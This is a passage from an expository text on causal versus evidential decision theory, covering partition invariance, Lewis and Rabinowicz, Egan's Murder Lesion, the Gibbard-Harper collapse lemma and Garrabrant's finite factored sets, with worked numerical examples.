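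The blood marker from the last section is a good test because it is a poor guide to the lesion. Imaging on smoking leaves the smoker's lesion and marker as they are, so half of her imaged credence is in "marker", and within that cell her imaged credence in the lesion is 0.8. Her imaged credence in cancer given the marker is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which makes smoking worth 10 − 74 = −64. Without the marker, her imaged credence in cancer is 0.26 and smoking is worth −16. The average of −64 and −16 is −40. Abstaining is worth −74 with the marker and −26 without it, which average −50.

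The table compares Joyce's averages with ordinary ones on four partitions. The last partition has four cells, one for each combination of having or not having the lesion and having or not having cancer.

| States | Smoke, ordinary | Abstain, ordinary | Smoke, Joyce | Abstain, Joyce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or no rain | −64 | −26 | −40 | −50 |
| Marker or no marker | −57.6 | −32.4 | −40 | −50 |
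| Lesion or no lesion | −40 | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| Lesion and cancer combined | −40 | −50 | −40 | −50 |

Weirich argued in 1980 that a causal theory needs a utility for an act and a state that is different from the utility of their conjunction. In his example, someone thinking of betting that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri considers what would happen if the capital is in fact St. Louis. The bettor supposes the bet subjunctively, as something he might do, and supposes indicatively that the capital is St. Louis, as something that may turn out to be true. "I bet and the capital is St. Louis" is a single proposition, so he can suppose it in only one of these ways.

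Weirich therefore uses U(A given S), the utility of the outcome that A would produce if S obtains. His simple formula looks like Sobel's theorem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia claims invariance for it only across partitions whose states are probabilistically independent of the act. A more complex formula removes the restriction:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) · U(A given (Sᵢ if A))

Here "Sᵢ if A" means that Sᵢ would obtain if the agent did A. With "cancer" and "no cancer" as states, the smoker's credence that she would get cancer if she smoked is 0.5. Smoking is worth −90 given that she would get cancer and 10 given that she wouldn't, so its expected value is again −40.

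### Can an agent with coarse credences use them?

The smoker can sort the possibilities by Paris weather in these formulas only because a separate rule already determines where each world's probability goes when she supposes that she smokes. That rule has to distinguish worlds with the lesion from worlds without it. The result therefore still depends on finer distinctions among worlds, even though it no longer depends on which states the formula uses.

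The agent in front of the lamp lacks that structure. She has a single credence of 0.5 in "not pressed, dark" and no opinion about circuits. To use Sobel's theorem, she needs U(press given dark), which depends on how much of the 0.5 belongs to worlds with an intact circuit. Her credences don't determine that share, so the value of pressing could be anything from −2.5 to 2.5.

The lamp agent could apply Joyce's formula to her own cells. His general account of supposition doesn't mention nearness. It requires that supposing A produce a probability function that gives A probability 1 and gives each proposition X at least the probability that "A and X" had before. She meets these conditions however she divides the mixed cell's probability between "pressed, lit" and "pressed, dark". For any such division, Joyce's formula gives the same value on her own partition and on every coarser one. If she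 assigns the whole 0.5 to "pressed, dark", the value of pressing is −2.5 on all of these partitions, although the right answer is 1.

Partition invariance is therefore easy to get, and it is little evidence that the value is correct. It doesn't favor CDT over Jeffrey's theory either, because conditioning on the act also meets Joyce's three conditions and turns his general formula into Jeffrey's. Joyce concludes that the two theories disagree only about which kind of supposition an agent should use to evaluate acts.

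The agent might do better to judge the causal quantities directly. Someone who has pressed many such buttons may be 0.7 confident that the lamp would light, without any view about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of expected utility that needs little more than such judgments. It multiplies the utility of each of the agent's basic desires and aversions by the probability that the act would realize it, then adds the results. If health is worth 4 and wisdom 8, and an act would bring each with probability 0.5, the act is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. Averaging over the four combinations of health and wisdom also gives 6 if they are equally likely. For the smoker, the sum is 10 for the pleasure of smoking plus 0.5 × (−100) for cancer, or −40.

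This method assumes that the utilities of separate desires add up. It also requires a credence of 0.5 that she would get cancer if she smoked. She can't get that number from her credences about smoking and cancer, which give 0.74 for cancer among smokers. A coarse agent who makes direct causal judgments doesn't have to describe worlds, but these judgments are additional opinions that she can't calculate from her credences in the cells.

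### Rabinowicz's criticism of Lewis

Lewis thought that his own theory and Sobel's were nearly the same. Rabinowicz disputed this in a 1982 paper, and the two then exchanged letters. Rabinowicz's comparison puts the theories in a common form. Sobel averages over worlds by their chances if the agent did A. Lewis averages by her conditional credences, using the dependency hypothesis K_w that is true at w:

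EU(A) = Σ_w P(w) · Σ_v P(v | A & K_w) · U(v)

Lewis's formula doesn't treat the act as evidence when it weights the dependency hypotheses, but it does when it averages over the outcomes within each one. This is harmless if the hypothesis and the act together fix the chances and the agent's credences follow those chances. According to Gallow, the theories agree under these conditions if Sobel's weights are the chances there would be if the agent did A.

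One of Rabinowicz's objections was that Sobel's theory takes account of how everything depends on the act, while Lewis's hypotheses cover only what the agent cares about. Lewis replied that he could always use finer hypotheses, which cover everything, without changing any expected utility, and Rabinowicz accepted this.

Two other objections concern hypotheses that rule out an act. Lewis's average has a value only if the agent gives some credence to the combination of the act A and the hypothesis K, so he required that she never be certain that such a combination is false. But Rabinowicz pointed out that there might be no world where A and K are both true, and it could still make sense to ask what would happen if she did A.

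If Lewis insists that every hypothesis contains a world for every act, Rabinowicz's theorem about "centered" chances poses a problem for him. Chances are centered if, at any world where the agent does A, that world has chance 1 given A. So if someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads, the relevant chance of heads given a toss is 1, though it can still be ½ if nobody tosses the coin.

To prove this, let u be a world in K where the agent does A. Because chances are centered, the chance of u given A is 1 at u. All worlds in K have the same chances given A, so the chance of u given A is 1 at each of them. At every world in K, doing A would therefore be certain to lead to u. So someone who accepts centered chances and Lewis's requirement must say that there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed.

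Lewis answered that counterfactuals are centered but chances are not. If a coin will be tossed and will land heads, then it would land heads if tossed, though it still has a 50 per cent chance of tails. Rabinowicz objected that Sobel had left open whether chances are centered, and that Lewis's way of equating the theories would make one of the options Sobel left open incoherent. This objection to calling the theories equivalent seems right, but it gives Lewis no reason to change his own theory if he has good grounds for rejecting centered chances.

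Lewis's letter also contains a case where the theories would favor different choices. Before a battle, you can spend all your money on armor that raises your chance of survival. You have trustworthy news from the future that you will survive, but no news about whether you bought the armor. Rabinowicz supposes that survival is worth 100, that poverty subtracts 10, and that the armor raises the chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3. Under Lewis's formula, you are certain to survive on every hypothesis, so buying scores 90 and not buying scores 100. Sobel's formula with ordinary chances leaves out the news, so buying scores about 57 and not buying about 33.

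With centered chances, which Rabinowicz prefers, which act is better depends on what you expect to do. At worlds where you buy the armor and survive, buying is worth 90 and not buying about 33. At worlds where you survive without it, buying is worth about 57 and not buying 100. So buying is better only if your credence that you will buy is above 13/30. Rabinowicz admits that it is strange for the better act to depend on that credence. Lewis had no idea what would be rational here, and excluded such cases from his theory.

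### The Faulty Signal Problem

Listwa (2018), in *The Faulty Signal Problem*, attacks Lewis's formula with a case that involves no chance. Bill has a remote control with two buttons, A and B, which sends a signal back in time. If the remote has short-circuited, either button sends the B-signal. Three worlds matter:

| World | Button | Remote | Signal sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | A | Working | A |
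| w | B | Short-circuited | B |
| x | A | Short-circuited | B |

The laws in the example more or less rule out pressing B without a short circuit, and Bill gives that possibility no credence. From u, where he presses A and there is no short circuit, the nearest world where he presses B is w, where there is one. But from w, the nearest world where he presses A is x, not u, because the remote stays short-circuited. Listwa calls this pattern a counterfactual asymmetry.

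Lewis's dependency hypotheses group together worlds that share the same nearest worlds for each act. World u belongs to a hypothesis K₁ on which A would send the A-signal and B would send the B-signal. Worlds w and x belong to K₂, on which either button would send the B-signal. Bill doesn't press B in any K₁ world. If he did, that world would be its own nearest B-world, but the nearest B-world to every world in K₁ is w, which is in K₂. The utility of "B and K₁" is therefore undefined, and so is the expected utility of pressing B.

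Sobel's formula handles this case. Suppose Bill's credences in u, w and x are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the A-signal is worth 10 and the B-signal 4. Pressing A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and pressing B scores 4. Pressing A is clearly better, since B is sure to send the B-signal, while A sends either that or the more valuable A-signal.

Listwa argues that the usual remedies fail. Giving some credence to every possible world doesn't help, and neither does treating conditional probabilities as basic, because B and K₁ aren't both true in any possible world. Dividing the hypotheses more finely doesn't add a world where both are true. Lewis's reply to Rabinowicz doesn't help either, because it concerned chance, which isn't involved here. Listwa concludes that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging, because Lewis's conditional credences still treat the agent as someone who produces evidence.

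The argument depends on the claim that w leads to x. Listwa defends this claim on the grounds that Bill believes either button would send the B-signal once the remote has short-circuited, and rejects the alternative, that the remote would have worked if Bill had pressed A in w, as backtracking. On that alternative, u and w would lead to each other and belong to the same hypothesis. But x would still belong to a hypothesis where Bill never presses B, so Lewis's formula would have a value only if Bill gave no credence to x.

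A defender of Lewis could also point out that his hypotheses are supposed to be independent of the agent's choice. Here K₁ is true in u, but K₂ would be true if Bill pressed B. So the case breaks an assumption of the theory, and Lewis could exclude it, as he excluded the armor. Excluding it would be a drawback, because he accepted that backward causation is possible.

A coarser partition would give Bill a recommendation. If he merges K₁ and K₂ into one cell, Lewis's formula gives 4 for pressing B and (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 8.5 for pressing A. This ranks the buttons correctly but overvalues A, because pressing A is evidence that the remote works. If pressing A also reduced the payoff by 4, Lewis's formula with the merged cell would still rank A higher, by 4.5 to 4, while Sobel's formula would rank B higher, by 4 to 3.6.

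## What happens when counterfactuals are themselves among the states?

An agent who doesn't know what causes an outcome can still ask what would happen if she acted, and she can use the possible answers as states. "If I pressed the button, the lamp would light" can be a cell of her partition even if she has never thought about circuits. But her credence in such a cell may change when she learns what she is going to do, which raises the question of whether she should use her earlier or later credence.

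### Murder Lesion

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, describes a case where this makes a difference. Mary wants Alfred dead and is deciding whether to shoot him. Compared with not shooting, a hit would leave her much better off and a miss would leave her much worse off. She has practiced, so she thinks she would probably hit. But she also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and more likely to aim badly when they do. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

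The following numbers are made up. Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.2. The probability that she shoots is 0.4 if she has it and 0.05 if she doesn't. Her shot would miss if she has the lesion and hit if she doesn't. A hit is worth 10, a miss −20 and not shooting 0.

In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco contrasts two partitions for this problem, one into "hit" and "not hit" and the other into "if I shot, I would hit" and "if I shot, I would not hit".

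"Hit" and "not hit" make poor states for Savage's formula. Mary's credence in a hit is only 0.04, mostly because she probably won't shoot, so shooting would score 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × (−20) = −18.8. The counterfactual cells avoid this problem because they concern what a shot would do, whether or not she fires one:

| | Would hit | Would miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
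| Doesn't shoot | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

CDT uses the totals in the bottom row. Shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so Mary should shoot. EDT uses only the row where she shoots. Her credence that she would hit, given that she shoots, is 0.04/0.12, or one third, so shooting is worth 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × (−20) = −10. Jeffrey's formula also gives −10 when the states are "hit" and "not hit", since its result doesn't depend on the partition.

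Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot. He agrees with CDT that the person in the smoking lesion case should smoke, but he objects that CDT sometimes recommends an act the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Some people have no clear judgment about Mary, so Egan adds a second case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die. Egan reports that nearly everyone thinks Paul shouldn't press it.

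Egan has no theory to replace CDT and wishes that he had one. Fusco turns his argument into a formula:

U_Egan(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

The weights are the credences in counterfactuals that the agent would have after learning that she does A. Fusco explains this formula's appeal through conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns exactly E should make her new credence in any proposition equal to her old credence in it given E. If Mary expects to know more after she chooses, it seems sensible for her to use what she expects to believe then. The formula also seems to fall between EDT and CDT, because it uses the agent's beliefs about causes but updates them on the act.

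### The collapse lemma

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper proved a result that rules out this middle position if counterfactuals obey modus ponens (if A and A □→ S are both true, so is S) and conditional excluded middle. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any world where A is true. If A □→ S is also true there, then S is true there, by modus ponens.
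2. Now suppose that A and S are both true. By conditional excluded middle, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. If A □→ not-S were true, modus ponens would make S false. So A □→ S is true.
3. Among worlds where A is true, S and A □→ S are therefore true at exactly the same ones. Hence P((A □→ S) & A) = P(S & A).
4. If P(A) isn't zero, we can divide both sides by it. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A).

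Mary's case illustrates the collapse lemma. The worlds where she shoots and would hit are the same as the worlds where she shoots and hits, and they have probability 0.04. So conditional on her shooting, the credence that she would hit and the credence that she hits are both one third.

The weights in the Egan formula are therefore Jeffrey's weights, and the formula always agrees with EDT. It implies that Mary should not shoot, but also that one should abstain in the smoking lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Egan therefore can't use it to support both his verdict about Mary and his verdict about smoking.

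Egan proves part of the lemma in a footnote to show that Mary's credence in the counterfactual falls below one half if she shoots. He uses only modus ponens, which gives P(A □→ S | A) ≤ P(S | A). The collapse also requires the reverse inequality, which comes from step 2.

Fusco points out that the proof needs only strong centering, not all of conditional excluded middle. Strong centering is the principle that if A is true at a world, that world is the single nearest A-world to itself. Lewis accepts it, even though he allows A-worlds to tie for nearest when A is false. Gibbard and Harper still need conditional excluded middle for the weights in their formula to add up to 1. But given the act, strong centering is enough, since exactly one Sᵢ is true at each world where the agent does A.

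### Counterfactuals about chance

Lewis avoided conditional excluded middle by using counterfactuals about chances. Mary's shot might have a 0.95 chance of hitting without the lesion and a 0.1 chance with it. Let c range over possible chance functions, and write [Ch = c] for the proposition that c gives the actual chances. In Fusco's presentation, the weight Lewis puts on a state S is:

Σ_c P(A □→ [Ch = c]) · c(S)

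Mary's expected chance of hitting is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, so shooting is worth 3.4. If she first conditions on shooting, her expected chance is 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.38, so shooting is worth −8.5.

Fusco argues that the lemma holds here too. Suppose that for any chance function c, either the chances would be c if the agent did A or they wouldn't be. This is more plausible than the original principle, because a heads-world and a tails-world can tie for nearest and still agree that the coin's chance of heads is one half. The derivation is:

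Σ_c P(A □→ [Ch = c] | A) · c(S)

= Σ_c P(Ch = c | A) · c(S)

= Σ_c P(Ch = c | A) · P(S | A & Ch = c)

= P(S | A)

The second line follows from the first by the same reasoning as before, with [Ch = c] in place of S. This step uses modus ponens and the weaker form of conditional excluded middle, and it assumes, as Lewis did, that each world has its own chance function. The third line uses the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that an agent's credences should match the chances when she knows them. The last line uses only the rules of probability.

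Fusco's printed derivation stops at the second line, which gives the expected chance of S given A. This doesn't always equal the agent's conditional credence. In Lewis's armor case, news from the future makes the buyer certain of surviving, although her chance is only 2/3. The Principal Principle doesn't apply to someone with such news, so the lemma fails in this case. It holds for Mary, who has no news from the future.

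### Were there only two quantities?

There seem to be three quantities: the probability of a state given the act, the probability that the state would obtain if the agent acted, and the probability of that counterfactual given that she acts. The lemma shows that the first and last are equal. Fusco suggests that a causal decision theorist could answer Egan by saying that there are only two quantities. On this reply, Egan's appeal to what Mary will believe after choosing is the evidential reasoning that causal theorists already reject in Newcomb's problem. *Smokers and psychos* likewise argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases.

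This answers the Egan formula, but Mary's problem still differs from Newcomb's in a way that the lemma doesn't cover. The lemma concerns what A would lead to, given A, but we can also ask what a different act would have led to, given A. If the agent in Newcomb's problem learns that she is taking one box, she is 95 per cent confident of the million, so taking one box is worth $950,000, but taking both would have been worth $951,000. Taking both is also worth $1,000 more than taking one if she learns that she is taking both. But if Mary learns that she is shooting, shooting is worth −10, and not shooting would have been worth 0. Someone could therefore object to shooting because, given that Mary shoots, not shooting would have been better, and still take both boxes.

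But the same test also counts against not shooting. If Mary learns that she isn't going to shoot, her credence that she would hit rises to 0.76/0.88, or about 0.86, and shooting would have been worth about 5.9. Whichever act she chooses, the other then looks better, so the test doesn't support Egan's verdict.

CDT's advice also depends on how likely Mary thinks she is to shoot. Suppose this credence changes as she deliberates, while her conditional credences in the lesion stay the same. CDT favors shooting only while her credence that she will shoot is below 13/35, or about 0.37. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* studies deliberation of this kind and argues that Murder Lesion isn't a counterexample to CDT.

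The reply that there were only two quantities assumes that P(A □→ S) can differ from P(S | A). Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the two are equal in Newcomb's problem, even before the agent conditions on her act. On his reading, a reliable predictor gets the choice right in nearly all nearby worlds. If the predictor is right in all of them, the million would be there if the agent took one box but not if she took both. With payoffs of 0, 10, 100 and 101, the counterfactual formula gives 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both. Dorst concludes that counterfactuals don't always track causation, since the choice still doesn't influence what is in the box.

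His main reason for this reading is that he can't see how the agent could be confident in the prediction without believing that it is right in most nearby worlds. But the smoking lesion is a case where a strong correlation doesn't carry over to the nearest worlds. Most smokers have the lesion and most non-smokers don't, yet if a smoker with the lesion had abstained, she would still have had it. Similarly, the predictor could be nearly always right even though each prediction would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently. The predictions do have this feature on the reading that Gibbard and Harper need, which holds the past fixed.

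### Learning without conditionalization

Fusco prefers to reply that an agent shouldn't use conditionalization for counterfactuals about chance. Some sentences affect our credences in ways that conditionalization can't reproduce. If you accept that it might rain, your credence in rain should be above zero. But if you had previously ruled rain out, conditioning on any proposition would leave your credence in it at zero. So accepting "it might rain" can't always amount to conditioning on a proposition.

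Fusco suggests that "if I did A, the chances would be c" is like this, and proposes another rule for it. When the agent does A, her new credence in S should be the average of the chances of S that A might produce, weighted by the credences she had in the chance counterfactuals before she acted.

This rule gives an implausible result when applied to Mary. Before acting, she expects a 0.78 chance of hitting, so the rule implies that her credence in a hit should be 0.78 once she knows that she is shooting. But only about 38 per cent of shooters in her position hit, and anyone who knew this could expect to win money by betting against her. Fusco only sketches the reply. In a fuller version, Mary might be able to take account of what shooting reveals about the lesion, but Fusco would then have to explain why she shouldn't also do so when deciding.

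The reply creates another problem for an agent who wants to use counterfactuals as states. The cells of a partition are propositions, so if a chance counterfactual doesn't express an ordinary proposition, it can't be a cell. Mary could still have a degree of confidence in it and use that confidence as a weight.

### Is strong centering true?

One can also resist the lemma by rejecting strong centering. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. Strong centering then implies that the coin would land heads if tossed, however random the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, doubt this, because two events can occur together without one making the other inevitable. They require only weak centering, which says that a world where A is true must be among its own nearest A-worlds but needn't be the only one. Modus ponens still holds, but step 2 of the proof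 can fail.

This blocks the original lemma, but it also makes the Egan formula hard to use in chancy cases. If both hits and misses are always among the nearest worlds where Mary shoots, "I would hit" and "I would miss" are false everywhere, and both weights are zero. She then has to use counterfactuals about chance, for which the lemma requires only modus ponens and the weaker form of conditional excluded middle, not strong centering. The lemma would fail only if the nearest worlds where she shoots differed in her chance of hitting. In Mary's case they don't, because they all keep the actual state of her brain.

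### Counterfactuals in Jeffrey's theory

Bradley and Stefánsson give a general method for treating counterfactuals as propositions alongside facts. Jeffrey's propositions are sets of possible worlds. Theirs are sets of lists of worlds. The first world in a list is the actual one, and each later world is the one that would be actual under a particular supposition. With one supposition, that Mary shoots, each list is a pair. Described coarsely, the pairs have these probabilities:

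| What actually happens | Would hit if she shot | Would miss if she shot |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots and hits | 0.04 | 0 |
| Shoots and misses | 0 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't shoot | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Facts are rows or combinations of rows, and counterfactuals are columns or combinations of columns. The two zeros come from strong centering, which Bradley and Stefánsson don't assume in general. But their simple model implies conditional excluded middle, because each list contains exactly one world for each supposition, and conditional excluded middle and weak centering together imply strong centering. They say a more general version of the model avoids conditional excluded middle.

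The agent assigns each list a probability and a utility. The value of a proposition is the average utility of its lists, weighted by their probabilities, so Jeffrey's rule still applies. By that rule, shooting is worth (0.04 × 10 + 0.08 × (−20))/0.12 = −10. Adding counterfactuals to the partition therefore doesn't turn EDT into CDT. To get the causal value of 4, Mary has to weight the two columns by her unconditional credences in them, 0.8 and 0.2.

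Bradley and Stefánsson also identify a condition, supposition independence, under which the difference disappears. It requires that whether S would hold if A were true be probabilistically independent of whether A is true. Mary's credences don't meet this condition, because her credence in "shoots and would hit" is 0.04 rather than 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096. With strong centering and supposition independence, P(A □→ S) equals P(S | A), and all three quantities in Fusco's discussion are the same. Bradley and Stefánsson's proof of this begins with the collapse lemma.

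Bradley and Stefánsson introduced these lists for a different purpose, to represent people who care about what could have happened. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a kidney, and a hospital can give it to one of them directly or toss a coin. Many people prefer the coin. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the value of tossing the coin is an average of the two, so it can't be higher than both. But "Bob gets it, and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" can be worth more than "Bob gets it, and would have got it either way". In *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) argues more generally that we can't reduce the desirability of a counterfactual to the desirability of facts.

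A finer description of the actual world could sometimes replace counterfactual cells. Someone eating at home might enjoy the meal less if the local restaurant would have served a better one. She may not need to value that counterfactual separately if her description of the actual world includes any regret she feels, but she does if it mentions only the food. Bradley and Stefánsson note that the assumption that only the actual world matters can hold when we describe worlds finely and fail when we describe them more coarsely. An agent with a coarse partition may therefore have more use for counterfactual cells than an agent with a fine one.

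As in the lamp example, Mary's credences in the facts don't determine her credence in the counterfactual. If she gives 0.04 to "shoots and hits", 0.08 to "shoots and misses" and 0.88 to "doesn't shoot", her credence that she would hit if she shot could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.92, and the causal value of shooting could be anywhere from −18.8 to 7.6. She also needs credences in combinations of facts and counterfactuals, such as 0.76 for "I won't shoot, but I would hit if I did". Without them, she couldn't work out how learning her own act should change her view of her aim. The number of these combinations, like the number of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, grows quickly as she considers more acts.

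Bradley and Stefánsson use a theorem by Ethan Bolker to show that an agent's preferences determine suitable probabilities and values. The theorem assumes that the agent ranks every proposition in the system and that each proposition divides into finer ones without end, but nobody has preferences that detailed. Mary can use the small table without such detailed preferences, as long as she can judge how likely she would be to hit.

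## What if the act itself is described too coarsely?

So far the agent's acts have been definite. She presses the button or doesn't, and Mary shoots or doesn't. But an agent can describe her acts as coarsely as she describes the states. A patient who decides to lower her cholesterol may not have decided how, and dividing the states more finely won't settle what would happen if she lowered it.

### Lowering total cholesterol

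Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical model with numbers for a case like the earlier cholesterol example, with HDL as the protective type and LDL as the harmful one. Each can be high or low. Total cholesterol is high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium if only one is high. The probability of heart disease is:

| | LDL low | LDL high |
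|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| HDL high | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose a patient has high HDL and high LDL, which gives her a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Lowering her total cholesterol to medium by reducing LDL would cut that probability to 0.1, but doing so by reducing HDL would raise it to 0.8. "Lower total cholesterol to medium" therefore covers both the best and the worst result in the table. Even if she knew exactly which state she was in, she would have no definite answer about what would happen if she lowered her total to medium.

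Conditional probability does give a single number. In the model, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently. So 32 per cent have only high LDL, 12 per cent have only high HDL, and the probability of heart disease given medium total cholesterol is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1)/0.44, or about 0.61. An insurer who knows only someone's total should use this figure. But it would mislead the patient, because it reflects how other people came to have medium cholesterol, and neither way of lowering hers leads to a probability of 0.61.

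Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes. They consider several answers to what setting total cholesterol to medium would do, including giving the whole range of effects, averaging over them using prior probabilities for the underlying causes, and saying "can't tell". Reporting 0.1 or 0.8 as the only possible answer would be misleading, yet a randomized trial would lead researchers to do this. A trial of a drug that lowers LDL would show a benefit, but researchers could not tell from its results that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could be harmful.

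A coarse description of an act can be specific enough for one outcome and too vague for another. In a second version of the model, the probability of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. It is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Lowering the total from high to medium reduces the risk to 0.3 however the patient does it. But the model also includes a disease whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and the effect on that disease still depends on how the patient lowers the total.

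The patient's doctors might be able to tell from data which version applies, even if they have never heard of HDL or LDL. In the first version, someone with medium total cholesterol who has the HDL-related disease probably has high HDL, which makes heart disease less likely. In the second version, once the doctors know the total, knowing about the other disease doesn't help them predict heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines use such patterns to infer causes. To recognize the second, harmless version, they have to relax the usual assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph, because the independence in that version depends on the exact probabilities. They don't have a general method that is both reliable and informative when manipulations may be ambiguous.

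### Finite factored sets

To say more generally when an act's description is specific enough, we need an account of what the act depends on and what depends on it. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) develops a framework that can provide one. Garrabrant points out that Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes start from a given list of variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may be using the wrong list. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possibilities and counts every partition of it as a variable.

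A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, each with at least two cells, such that choosing one cell from each partition always leaves exactly one possibility. Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* illustrates this with four numbers, which we can take to be 0, 1, 2 and 3. One partition separates small numbers (0 and 1) from large ones (2 and 3), and another separates even from odd. Choosing "large" and "odd" leaves only 3, and every other pair of choices also leaves one number, so these two partitions are the factors. A finite factored set is a finite set with a factorization.

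The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which of its cells we are in. The talk uses the Game of Life, a simulation in which fixed rules decide whether each square of a grid is alive or dead at each step. The factors are the squares' starting states. A square's state one step later depends on nine of them, so those nine are its history.

Garrabrant uses histories to define time and independence. One partition comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. He allows only probability distributions that make the factors independent, so orthogonal partitions are independent too. He also defines orthogonality given further information, and proves that it holds exactly when the partitions are conditionally independent under every allowed distribution.

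### Two switches

Garrabrant applies this framework to choice in a blog post on "counterfactable" events, listed on LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page. Let W be a partition that records the features of the world the agent cares about, and let the history of an event E be the history of the partition into E and not-E. Then E is counterfactable relative to W if, given E, every partition whose history lies within E's history is orthogonal to W. Garrabrant describes this as E screening off its own history from W. Roughly, once we know that E happened, we learn nothing more about W from further details of how E came about.

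Suppose there are two independent switches, each up with probability ½. The factors are the two switches' positions, and W records only the first. Let E be "at least one switch is up", which has both switches in its history. Given E, the first switch is up with probability 2/3. But if we also learn that the second switch is down, the first must be up. This further detail changes the probabilities for W, so E isn't counterfactable.

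"The first switch is up" and "the second switch is up" are both counterfactable. Each has only one switch in its history and fixes that switch's position, so there is nothing more to learn about how it came about. Each is also a way for E to be true, but they have different consequences for W:

| What we suppose | Probability that the first switch is up |
|---|---|
| The first switch is up | 1 |
| The second switch is up | 1/2 |
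| At least one is up, by conditioning | 2/3 |
| At least one is up, by nearest worlds | 5/8 |

The last row uses imaging, which moves the ¼ probability that both switches are down to the nearest worlds. The worlds where only the first switch is up and those where only the second is up are equally near. Splitting the ¼ equally between them adds 1/8 to the ½ already on worlds where the first switch is up, for a total of 5/8. Other splits would give anything from ½ to ¾.

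Garrabrant gives a rule for counterfactable events that needs no measure of nearness. To suppose E, we leave every factor outside E's history as it is, and set the factors inside it to their values in some possibility where E is true. For example, if both switches are down and we suppose the second is up, we change the second and leave the first down. If we try this with "at least one is up", both switches are in the history. We can copy their positions from a possibility where the first is up or from one where it is down, and the rule gives conflicting answers about W.

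The coarser W is, the easier it is for an act to be counterfactable. If W records only whether a lamp in another building is lit, and neither switch affects that lamp, "at least one is up" is counterfactable. If W distinguishes every possibility, an event is counterfactable only if it fixes particular values for some of the factors and leaves the others entirely open. In the cholesterol models, when heart disease responds only to the total, "total cholesterol is medium" is counterfactable relative to heart disease, but not relative to the disease that depends on HDL. So the fewer outcomes an agent cares to distinguish, the less precisely she has to describe her acts.

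### Evidential and causal ways of adding detail

Garrabrant compares an event like "at least one is up" to an image with a lower resolution than the screen, which there is no single best way to display. He proposes replacing the event with a more specific one that is counterfactable and whose history contains no new factors. Evidential and causal decision theory then become two ways of choosing the more specific event.

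The evidential way is to list every setting of the factors in E's history that makes E true, and choose one at random according to their probabilities given E. For the switches, the settings are "both up", "only the first up" and "only the second up", each with probability 1/3. The first switch is up in two of them, so it is up with probability 2/3, the same as conditioning on E.

The causal way starts with a causal graph and builds a factored set from it. There is one factor for each variable in the graph, but the cells of the factor aren't the variable's values. They are the possible rules by which the variable could respond to its direct causes. In the smoking lesion case, where the lesion influences smoking, the smoking factor has four cells:

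- She smokes with or without the lesion.
- She smokes only if she has the lesion.
- She smokes only if she doesn't have the lesion.
- She never smokes.

"She smokes" has both the lesion and this rule in its history. It isn't counterfactable relative to a W that records whether she gets cancer, because learning more about how she came to smoke can reveal whether she has the lesion. The causal theorist replaces it with "she smokes with or without the lesion", which gives CDT's earlier figure of 0.5 for the probability of cancer. The evidential theorist instead chooses a combination of lesion and rule at random from those where she smokes, which gives EDT's earlier figure of 0.74.

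Suppose the agent's options are the four rules. Each is counterfactable, and each is independent of the lesion because the factors are independent. Conditioning on "she smokes with or without the lesion" therefore leaves the probability of cancer at 0.5. Jeffrey's formula then gives −40 for this option and −50 for never smoking, the same values as CDT. Garrabrant shows that the theories agree in general when all the available acts are counterfactable and CDT is defined for them. They may fill in different details, but those details don't affect anything the agent cares about.

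Given this result, the dispute is now about how to describe the act. An evidential theorist can accept everything in the last paragraph but deny that a smoker ever chooses between such rules. If the lesion influences her deliberation, she may smoke even though it isn't true that she would have smoked anyway.

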